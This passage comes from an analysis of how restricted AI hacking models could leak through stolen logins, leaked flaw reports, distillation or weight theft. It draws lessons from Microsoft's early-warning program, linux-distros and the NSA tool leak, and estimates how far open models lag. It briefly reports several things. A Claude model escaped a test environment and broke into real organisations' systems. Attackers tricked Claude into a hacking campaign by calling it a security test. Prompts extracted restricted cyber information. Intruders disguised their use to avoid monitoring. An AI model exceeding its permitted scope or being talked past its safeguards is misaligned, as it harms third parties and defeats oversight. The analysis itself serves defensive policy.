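One kind of leak can lead to another. An intruder with a stolen login can use the model to find new flaws, and will still know about them after the developer closes the account.

### The Mythos Preview incident

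Outsiders reportedly began using Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this on 21 April, citing an anonymous source who feared reprisal. The source said that a handful of people in a private online forum had used the model regularly since the launch. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes the forum as a Discord channel for people who gather information about unreleased AI models. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are strong evidence that it had access.

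Bloomberg reported that an employee of an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped the group, which guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past habits. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group knew about those habits from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool through which the hackers had entered. A weakness in one supplier's software thus exposed another supplier's data, which helped outsiders exploit a contractor's access.

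Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems outside its own that a supplier used. On 22 April, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, the company added that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* notes that Anthropic had not confirmed how widely the group used the model, for how long, or whether it found any vulnerabilities. The company doesn't appear to have published the results of its investigation, so the explanation of how the group got in still rests on Bloomberg's reporting.

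The least certain part is what the group did with the model. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays that the group did not use it for cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware reports that members asked for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. The members reportedly described themselves as curious. All of this may be true, but they had broken the rules and had good reason to make their conduct sound harmless. The live demonstration proved only that they could use the model that day. Anthropic's logs might show how they had used it on other days.

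Someone with worse intentions would not have needed long to produce working exploits. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model in the evening to find ways of taking over a machine remotely, and had complete, working exploits by morning. If the group's account is right, it had access for at least fourteen nights. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report", so it is unclear whether the company had noticed anything before journalists asked.

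David Lindner, chief information security officer at the security firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. That is a reasonable argument about large programs, but this incident is poor evidence for it because the reported weak point was a supplier to Anthropic, not a Glasswing partner. Admitting five companies instead of about fifty would not have closed this route, since the supplier would presumably have had the same access.

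Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet while working in or with an outside firm's test environment. The model then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. These were not access leaks, because no outsider got to use the model. But testing firms and other contractors may handle a restricted model before the first recipient does, and they don't appear in a program's published membership, so a developer that counts only its recipients will underestimate how many organisations could leak access.

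The April incident is still a warning about recipients, because their accounts also depend on systems that the developer doesn't run. If someone could get in through a contractor that Anthropic chose and paid, someone could also get in through a hospital's contractor.

### Logins in recipients' hands

The risk of access leaking depends more on the number of people who can log in than on the number of organisations. If 200 organisations each filled all 25 places that Anthropic allows them in its highest tier, 5,000 people would have logins. Any of them could lend their login to a colleague, have it stolen or leave it on a contractor's machine. A hostile state could also recruit an employee, or put pressure on a company that does business in its territory.

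The clearest public case of concern about a partner itself is SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, whose alleged Chinese ties worried US officials. The company denied having any, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, but Anthropic cut off its access as soon as the White House asked. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the company had joined Glasswing only in early June, days before the US export controls. A developer can evidently remove a recipient quickly once someone raises a concern about it.

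The public evidence does not show that SK Telecom leaked anything. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Lindner had gone further in April and told Fortune that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. Chinese intelligence services are certainly more capable than a chat group, but that doesn't show they got in.

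How soon a developer notices a misused account depends partly on how heavily the intruder uses it. In 2025, a group that investigators linked to the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations after persuading the model that it was taking part in a legitimate security test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* reports that the model carried out 80% to 90% of the operation. Anthropic called the pace of requests "physically impossible" for a team led by people, and discovered the campaign during routine monitoring. The Discord group reportedly kept its requests modest and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

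An intruder in a recipient's account could be harder to spot than the 2025 attackers were. Recipients are supposed to run large automated searches and, in the higher tiers, to build exploits, so neither the number of requests nor their content would necessarily look wrong. An intruder using a tester's account wouldn't need a false story, because the account's owner really does test systems for a living. The developer would have to rely on other signs, such as logins from a new country or a sudden interest in software that the recipient doesn't use.

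Some of the same ability can escape without going through a recipient. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that in June, Amazon researchers used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks out of Fable 5, Anthropic's public model. Changing the number of recipients does not affect this route.

### Details of unfixed flaws

A thief can cause a findings leak without using the model. The model's answer ends up in a list of bugs, an email to a supplier or a slide for the board, where any reader can copy it. The developer's logs show only the recipient's original request. The first sign of a leak may be an attack that uses the flaw the model reported, though the attacker might have found it independently.

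Leaked knowledge of a flaw can't be taken back, but it loses its value as people install the patch. Leaks of findings are therefore worse when repairs are slow. If a software maker fixes a flaw within a week and sends the patch to every user automatically, a thief has little time to use it. A flaw in a pump controller that operators can update only once a year could remain useful to the thief for many months.

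Recipients differ greatly in how much they add to this risk. A browser maker that searches its own code collects secrets about its own product, but it held such secrets long before it had the model. A security vendor may hold lists of weaknesses for hundreds of customers, so one break-in there could expose them all. When several recipients search the same open-source library, each may store its own description of the same unfixed flaw, and a leak from the least careful recipient is enough to reveal it.

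Governments may hold the most sensitive findings. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that testing with Mythos revealed flaws in secret US systems. A foreign intelligence service might prefer a list of those flaws to a month of access to the model, because the list would spare it the hard work of finding a way in. A government agency with excellent controls on its model accounts could still cause a very serious leak if it protected a report of such flaws badly.

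Some holders of findings are not on any list of recipients. By early November, Anthropic, the software's maintainers and in some cases an outside checking firm held about 4,450 reports of unpatched flaws, some probably mistaken, from Anthropic's scans of open-source software. They would hold these reports even if Glasswing had no members. People told about vulnerabilities in advance were also leaking them long before AI models existed.

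Information could also leak through the companies that host models. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three firms that run AI models for others. In response, OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many such firms, removed 125 connections from the options it offers customers who want no record kept. A defender's prompt can contain private source code or describe a flaw, so such thefts could expose findings even if neither the recipient nor the developer made a mistake. The large clouds that served Mythos Preview may protect their customers much better than these three firms did, so the case is a poor guide to how often those clouds would lose data.

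### Distillation through customer accounts

Security work is well suited to distillation because a computer can often check the answers. It can test whether an exploit works or a patch blocks it, so a company that has collected another model's outputs can train only on those that pass.

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The accusation is a good reason to take distillation seriously, but it concerns American models in general and is not evidence that any of the six companies used a defender program.

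A rival collecting model outputs would usually have had easier sources than a recipient's account. The public Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, so anyone can buy outputs that reflect much of that model's general skill. A recipient's account is valuable for the answers the public version withholds. A rival that already had plenty of ordinary outputs might therefore want a few recipient accounts just to get outputs on security work.

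A rival could set up a front company and apply for an account, or buy logins from a thief. It could also pay an employee of a genuine recipient to copy old sessions. The developer might never notice this copying, since the recipient had a good reason to make every request. A bank that has scanned all its software may already have archived thousands of worked examples, including failed attempts and their corrections. Customers with output-only access hold much less of this material because they see the finished patch but not the steps that led to it.

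Developers can look for signs of distillation, such as accounts that ask for far more than their owners should need or questions that seem designed to cover a subject systematically. These signs are less helpful with recipients, who routinely scan large amounts of code, and a careful distiller can spread the work over many accounts. Once the developer is sure that distillation is happening, it can close the accounts, but it can't remove the answers from the rival's computers or the resulting skill from the rival's model.

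Distillation takes time because a rival has to collect the model's answers, train on them and test the result. The new model may still be weaker than the original at the hardest tasks. A stolen login gives an attacker the full model immediately. If defenders have a head start of only a few months, an access leak that the developer is slow to notice could therefore do more harm than distillation that begins on the same day.

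### Who can reach the weights?

Recipients of hosted access can't leak a model's weights just by losing a password. The people who could leak them are mainly workers at the developer or a hosting company, and intruders who get into those companies' systems. Two incidents in October 2026 concerned the developers' own security.

Cathedral, a start-up founded by four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, set AI agents to work on Anthropic's systems under a program that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral, the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of business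 systems, but said the agents never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights.

Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the same weaknesses. It accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as it could.

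No recipient took part in the intrusion, and on the available evidence it did not come close to exposing the weights, because the systems Cathedral entered did not hold them. But it matters to recipients because eSecurity Planet reported that some customers' contact and account details were exposed, and these would help a thief decide whom to deceive if recipients were among those customers. It also matters because ordinary companies buy the same kinds of business software. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, called connecting outside apps to company systems an enormous problem for everyone. Many water utilities would probably take longer than Anthropic to notice such an intruder.

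In the second incident, which involved an alleged insider, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October after the company found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, reports that the engineer had joined in July 2025 and, according to the criminal complaint, had no authority to attend meetings in that room. Compton and Casiano (2026), in *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*, describe the room as a place for confidential talks about research, product plans and business opportunities. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

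Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026) reports that it was not immediately clear what the device had recorded, if anything. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights. The case shows that a developer can't treat its own building as safe and worry only about outsiders. Cutting a program from 200 organisations to 20 would not change the access that the developer's own engineers have. The case will not show how trustworthy recipients are, even if prosecutors prove everything they allege.

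A recipient's access could still put the weights at risk indirectly. A thief who took over a recipient's account could have the model search for flaws in the software that the developer or its hosts use. Cathedral's agents found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, although those systems were much easier targets than the ones that store weights. Nobody has reported a weight leak that began this way, and the developer's screening might stop an attempt. But the risk is a reason to treat a recipient's stolen login as a problem for the developer too.

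Hosting adds to the risk more directly, because each company that serves a model has staff, buildings and suppliers that a thief could try to exploit. New recipients can usually share a site that is already running, but some require a new one. Government teams use Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, for example, so the model has to run in that separate cloud too. GovCloud may well be safer than many commercial data centres, and hosts can encrypt weights and limit who can access them. But the first agency to need a separate cloud still adds a place from which someone could steal the model. Later agencies that use the same cloud add only logins and findings. An agency that insisted on running the model in its own building would add another place to steal it from.

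## What happened when vulnerability secrets were shared in advance before?

The AI programs are all less than a year old, too short a record to show how often recipients leak. Software companies have shared similar secrets for much longer. Since 2008, Microsoft has told selected security firms about flaws in its products shortly before releasing the patches, and Linux developers and chip makers have made their own arrangements. Members of these schemes get details of particular flaws but no tool for finding more, so the schemes' history is most useful for judging findings leaks.

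### How Microsoft's early warnings work

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Before 2008, criminals and security researchers waited for that day, then raced to work out the flaws from the patches, according to a Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished in 2021. Microsoft's *Security through Collaboration* explains that attackers had become much faster at producing exploits, so the company wanted to give security vendors more time. It set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to do this.

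A member gets a technical description of each flaw and sometimes proof-of-concept code, a short program that triggers it. The member's engineers use these to write a rule that detects and blocks attempts to exploit the flaw, then add the rule to their antivirus software or firewall. Customers then have some protection even if, like many, they haven't installed the patch. According to Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, published in November 2026, 38% of critical exposures from the monthly patches stay open for more than five days, while an attacker can build a working exploit within hours.

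TechCentral put the membership at 81 in 2021, and The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) puts it at around 100, including at least 19 Chinese companies. Every member signs a non-disclosure agreement, and Microsoft excludes firms that sell attack tools. Microsoft also requires members to report after each release on the protections they built, and it can remove members that don't build any.

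### The proven leak

In March 2012, Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Two days later, code that could crash unpatched machines was circulating publicly. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code appeared to match what it had given MAPP members. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, recognised a data packet in the code as one he had written.

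That May, Wee announced in *MAPP Update* that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network-security company, had broken its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from MAPP. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* reports that DPTech had leaked the proof-of-concept code. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* reports that Microsoft would not explain how it had identified the company or exactly what DPTech had done. It is therefore unclear whether anyone passed the code on deliberately.

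This is the only MAPP leak that Microsoft has publicly confirmed and traced to a member. The known harm was small because the code became public after the patch and could crash a machine but not take it over. But Microsoft could compare the code with its own files only because someone had published it, so it might never have known about the leak if the same material had gone secretly to one hacking group.

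### Suspicions over Exchange and SharePoint

In early 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state broke into more than 60,000 email systems running Microsoft Exchange. TechCentral reports that Microsoft had told MAPP's top tier about the flaw around 18 February. SecurityWeek, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some members received proof-of-concept code on 23 February. Many of the break-ins happened on the last weekend of February. Microsoft brought its patch forward by a week, to 2 March. Its investigation focused on at least two Chinese MAPP members.

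No member can have revealed the flaw to the attackers, who had already been using it for six weeks when the members were told. Schneier, in *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes the security researcher Nick Weaver, who notes that two groups had detected the attacker on 5 and 6 January. The timing still looks bad for the members. One of them could have tipped off the attackers that a patch was coming, which would explain why quiet spying on chosen targets became a mass attack, or could have passed the exploit to other groups. Weaver allowed that the attackers may have guessed. Microsoft told the Journal that it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company, as Gizmodo reports, and promised consequences for any member it found responsible, but it has not publicly named one.

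The 2025 case began in May, when a Vietnamese researcher at a hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Members received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempted attacks to 7 July, a day before the patch. The attackers went on to breach more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

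Childs was sure that someone had leaked, partly because the attackers' exploit also got around the patch that Microsoft released the next day. But Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* also quotes Satnam Narang of Tenable, another security company, who pointed out that a researcher had reproduced the attack with help from Google's Gemini. The attackers could have done something similar. The contest's organisers had seen the flaw in May, so members were not the only outsiders who knew about it. A Microsoft spokesman said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

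| Case | When members learned of the flaw | When attacks or public code appeared | Patch | Status of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Desktop, 2012 | Before the patch; exact date not public | Public code on 15 March | 13 March | Proven; Microsoft removed DPTech |
| Exchange, 2021 | About 18 to 23 February | First attacks in early January; mass attacks in late February | 2 March | Suspected; no member named |
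| SharePoint, 2025 | 24 June to 7 July | Attempted attacks from 7 July | 8 July, with further fixes later that month | Suspected; no findings published |

As AI models get better at finding flaws, an attack just before a patch becomes weaker evidence of a leak, because attackers are more likely to have found the flaw themselves. That will make it harder to hold any particular recipient of an AI model responsible.

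### Microsoft keeps its members but sends some of them less

Part of the concern about Chinese members comes from a 2021 law that, as Claims Journal describes it, requires companies and researchers to report vulnerabilities to a Chinese ministry within 48 hours. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne found that the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, can see those reports. The Wire China found that 12 of the 19 Chinese members were official supporters of a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security. Ten of them were in a category that has to submit at least 20 flaws a year. These ties create a temptation to hand over Microsoft's secrets, but they don't show that any of the firms did so.

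Because the reporting deadline is 48 hours, it matters how long before the patch a company hears about a flaw. A company that hears 24 hours before the patch doesn't have to report the flaw until after the patch is out. If the law covers flaws that a company learns about in confidence, one that heard about the SharePoint flaw on 24 June would have had to report it by 26 June, 12 days before the patch.

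In July 2025, Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries with such reporting laws. Its spokesman said they would instead get a more general description at the same time as the patches, but Microsoft's current rules give them general information six hours early. Other members get 24 hours' or five days' notice, depending on their record, and an invited group helps test the guidance before it goes out.

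Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Antiy Labs are still on Microsoft's list of partners. Removing them would have left their customers less protected, and Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that their membership helps the US see what China can do. Sending them less information instead also means Microsoft doesn't have to identify who leaked, which it has publicly done only once. But honest members in those countries then have less time to protect their customers.

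### Short embargoes or small circles?

Linux comes in many versions, called distributions, that share much of their code. If one distribution's team publishes a fix, attackers can use it to find the same flaw in the others. The teams therefore coordinate on a private mailing list called linux-distros. The list's rules, set out in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, allow members to keep a flaw secret for at most 14 days and recommend less than seven.

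Members may tell only colleagues who need the information to prepare a fix, and they may not ship the fix to customers early. A member that leaks must alert the list at once, investigate, and explain how it will prevent another leak. To join, a distribution needs someone to vouch for it and at least a year's record of releasing fixes within ten days of flaws becoming public, since a team that takes months to release fixes wouldn't gain much from two weeks' notice.

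The members argued about the time limit in early 2012. In January, the list's administrator, who writes as Solar Designer, had extended the limit to as much as 19 days so that teams wouldn't have to publish just before or during a weekend, he explained on another Openwall list. Less than two weeks later he proposed 7 to 11 days instead. He argued that shorter embargoes leave less time for a leak, for someone else to discover the flaw, or for a member to publish by accident. Teams that finish early also don't have to hold back their fixes as long.

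Marc Deslauriers, an engineer at Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu distribution, disagreed. In *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* (Deslauriers, 2012), he wrote that a week was too short to adapt and test complicated patches. He predicted that teams would keep flaws to themselves until their own fixes were ready, or would contact each other directly instead of using the list. If he was right, a very short limit would give some teams less time to prepare and would move secrets to places where the list's rules don't apply. The limit is now 14 days again.

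Spectre and Meltdown needed much longer. These processor design flaws let a program read memory it should not have been able to see. Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Fixing them required changes to operating systems, web browsers, cloud services and the low-level code inside the chips. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after the report, although Project Zero normally allows 90 days.

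The companies kept this secret for so long by not telling many of the people it affected. The largest cloud companies and the makers of the main operating systems had time to prepare, but some smaller cloud companies and the OpenBSD project did not. Intel didn't tell the US government's computer emergency team before the news came out, though the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba.

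The embargo ended six days early, without any known leak by a member. Linux developers work in public, and late in 2017 outsiders wondered why they were rushing in a major change to how the system separates its own memory from other programs. On 26 December, an AMD engineer explained in a public message why AMD's chips didn't need the change, which revealed roughly where the flaw was. The Register reported the flaw on 2 January, and the companies published the details the next day. By then, two other research teams had found Meltdown independently.

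The long embargo still achieved much of what the companies wanted. Many of the most important patches were ready or nearly ready, and nobody had reported an attack that used the flaws. But teams that hadn't been told in advance had to start their repairs on the day attackers learned the details.

A rough way to compare these schemes is to multiply the number of holders by the number of days they hold a secret. A hundred MAPP members with 24 hours' notice hold a flaw for 100 member-days. Ten companies that share one for seven months hold it for more than 2,000 company-days. Microsoft can tell many members because it has already written the patch, and they only need time to build their blocking rules. The chip makers had to tell the people who would write the patches, so they couldn't keep the period short and tried to limit the number of holders instead.

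Defenders with early access to AI models are often in the chip makers' position, because they find flaws that have no patch yet. A 14-day limit on secrecy would expose a utility that is still waiting for a manufacturer's fix, so letting fewer people read the report would protect it better.

### When a government lost its own exploits

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that researchers traced to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The first batch included exploits for widely used firewalls. In April 2017, the group released exploits for Windows, including EternalBlue, which the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years.

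Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the exploit leaked, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. Many organisations had not installed the patch, so in May the WannaCry attack was able to use the exploit to spread to about 150 countries, disrupting hospitals across England. NotPetya, another destructive attack, also used EternalBlue in June.

The NSA let few people know about the flaw, but it kept the flaw secret for years instead of having it fixed, because it was useful for spying. Defenders who use an AI model to find flaws have no such reason to wait, so this case isn't a fair guide to how long their secrets would last. It does show that a government agency with strict security can lose a whole collection of tools at once. The public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers got them.

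The case also shows how long a loss can go unnoticed. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had been using versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools after seeing them used in an attack. If so, the NSA could have lost those exploits simply by using them, without any theft or careless employee.

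### How often have members leaked?

MAPP is the only one of these schemes with enough public information to estimate roughly how often it leaked. By mid-2025 it had run for about 17 years, with one proven leak and two suspected ones. If it averaged 80 members, that is 1,360 member-years. It may have had fewer members in its early years, which would make the leak rates per member higher.

| Which leaks count | For the whole program | Per member per year | Per member per month |
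|---|---|---|---|
| Proven only (1) | One in 17 years | 0.07% | 0.006% |
| Proven and suspected (3) | One in about 6 years | 0.22% | 0.018% |

These rates are very low, but they are uncertain because they rest on a single leak. Even if Microsoft detected every leak, one in 1,360 member-years is compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a true rate about five and a half times as high or with a much lower one.

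Microsoft almost certainly didn't detect every leak. It caught the 2012 leak because the code became public, and it began the later investigations because attackers had hit thousands of systems in one case and hundreds in the other. If a member gave one flaw to an intelligence service that used it carefully against three targets, the leak would probably not appear in the table. Nobody knows what proportion of leaks came to light. On the other hand, counting the suspected leaks could make the estimate too high, since Microsoft has not publicly established that either happened.

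The average also obscures differences between members. The proven leak came from a Chinese company, and the suspicions about Exchange and SharePoint also centred on Chinese members. If there were about a dozen Chinese members on average and they caused all three leaks, their leak rate would be about 1.5% per member per year, while the other members would have no known leaks. This difference could be exaggerated, because investigators may have looked hardest at the companies they already distrusted. But it suggests that the choice of members, and the laws they must obey, may matter more than adding ten or twenty members.

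A similar estimate for linux-distros would require a history of its members and their leaks, which its rules don't include. Spectre and Meltdown can't provide a leak rate either, since they shared one embargo, nor can the Shadow Brokers case, which is famous because the loss was so large.

### How hosted access differs

Anyone who reads a description of a flaw can pass it on, and Microsoft can't see whether a member's employee has photographed a screen or repeated the details to someone. It has used watermarks, small differences between copies that can identify whose copy leaked, but TechCentral could not establish whether it used them in the Exchange case. Watermarks also help only if Microsoft sees the leaked copy, and a spy can remove them by rewording the description.

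The developer of a hosted AI model can usually log requests and close a stolen account, so a single access leak is easier to contain than a leaked flaw, provided somebody notices it. In the April 2026 Mythos Preview incident, outsiders reportedly kept their access for two weeks.

An open account, though, is much more useful to an intruder than a MAPP notice. The notice describes flaws that Microsoft is about to patch, whereas an intruder with a model can look for new ones in any software. Access also lasts longer. A MAPP member with 24 hours' notice each month holds fresh secrets for about 12 days a year, while a recipient's login may work every day. If the chance of a leak rose in proportion to time, a recipient's yearly rate would be about 30 times the MAPP member's. The difference is probably smaller, because a company that intends to betray its partner can do so on the first day. The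 extra time matters more for leaks caused by stolen passwords and careless contractors.

MAPP's members are also security companies, which ought to be better at protecting accounts than a small hospital or water utility. Microsoft's investigations of MAPP leaks were mainly about whether members had kept their promises, so they provide little evidence about how often thieves would steal logins from honest recipients. Such theft may be the greater danger when a developer admits hundreds of ordinary organisations.

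MAPP's record applies much more directly to the reports AI models produce. A recipient with a saved list of unpatched flaws holds the same kind of secret as a MAPP member, often for much longer and without a patch on the way.

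## How long would the head start last without a leak?

A leak deprives defenders of only the time left before rivals catch up, so a developer should worry more about a leak if its lead would otherwise last longer. The tests published since April allow a rough estimate of how long that lead would last.

### Anthropic's forecast, six months on

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

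On 30 April, 23 days after Glasswing opened, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published test results that put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost level with Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders' head start was "disappearing faster than expected". As Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out, GPT-5.5 was generally available, although its public version refused many security requests.

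The other rivals are more worrying because they publish their weights. *AISI's Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, now matches Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on three simulated networks. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, five months after Anthropic's forecast. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another Chinese open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, against 81% for K3.1 Pro. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had crossed the Mythos threshold even earlier. Its weights were public by about early September.

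Whether four companies count as "many" is debatable. But all four arrived before the forecast period began, so Anthropic, if anything, overestimated how long defenders' head start would last.

### What the tests measured

AISI tests models on narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each narrow task covers one skill, such as working out how a program functions without its source code. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

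AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level narrow tasks. No model could solve any such task before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts; the earlier version had failed every time. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may therefore have been longer than the first comparison suggested, though ten attempts per model are still too few to be sure.

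By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported this after it and AISI tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

| Model | Can anyone download it? | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Average steps, out of 32 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | No | None | 16 | AISI |
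| Mythos Preview, first version (April) | No | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | No | 6 of 10 | – | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | No | 3 of 10 | – | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Yes | None reported | 11 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Yes | 1 of 10 | 17 | CAISI |
| Strongest US models by July | No | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 | CAISI |

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network. Nobody defends it, a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and its designers left a path for an attacker to find. The scores are good evidence of which model is ahead, but weaker evidence of how much damage any model could do.

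### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and strip out its safeguards. Once an open-weight model catches up with a restricted one, attackers no longer need a recipient's login.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure came from 70 narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The 7-month figure came from cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI trusts the ranges less for estimating the lag because it has only a few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the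 open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The estimate has held up since. K3.1 Pro came out four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded in December that the gap was broadly unchanged.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. If that lag runs from GLM-5.3's release, the model was only about as good as the best closed models of February or March. That would make it slightly worse than Mythos Preview, which contradicts Lambert. If Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, Mythos Preview's head start over people using open-weight models lasted about five months, counting from 7 April. At most, it lasted about seven months, until K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

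Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of only four months across all abilities in 2026. They may trail further in hacking, partly because some developers hold them back. According to Constantin, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, 9.5 percentage points more than the released model. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% in July, so the cut removed about a sixth of three months' progress. That helps defenders, but it probably gave them only weeks.

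Open models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was considerably weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run, so it may not need to be very reliable.

### Criminals, states and everyone else

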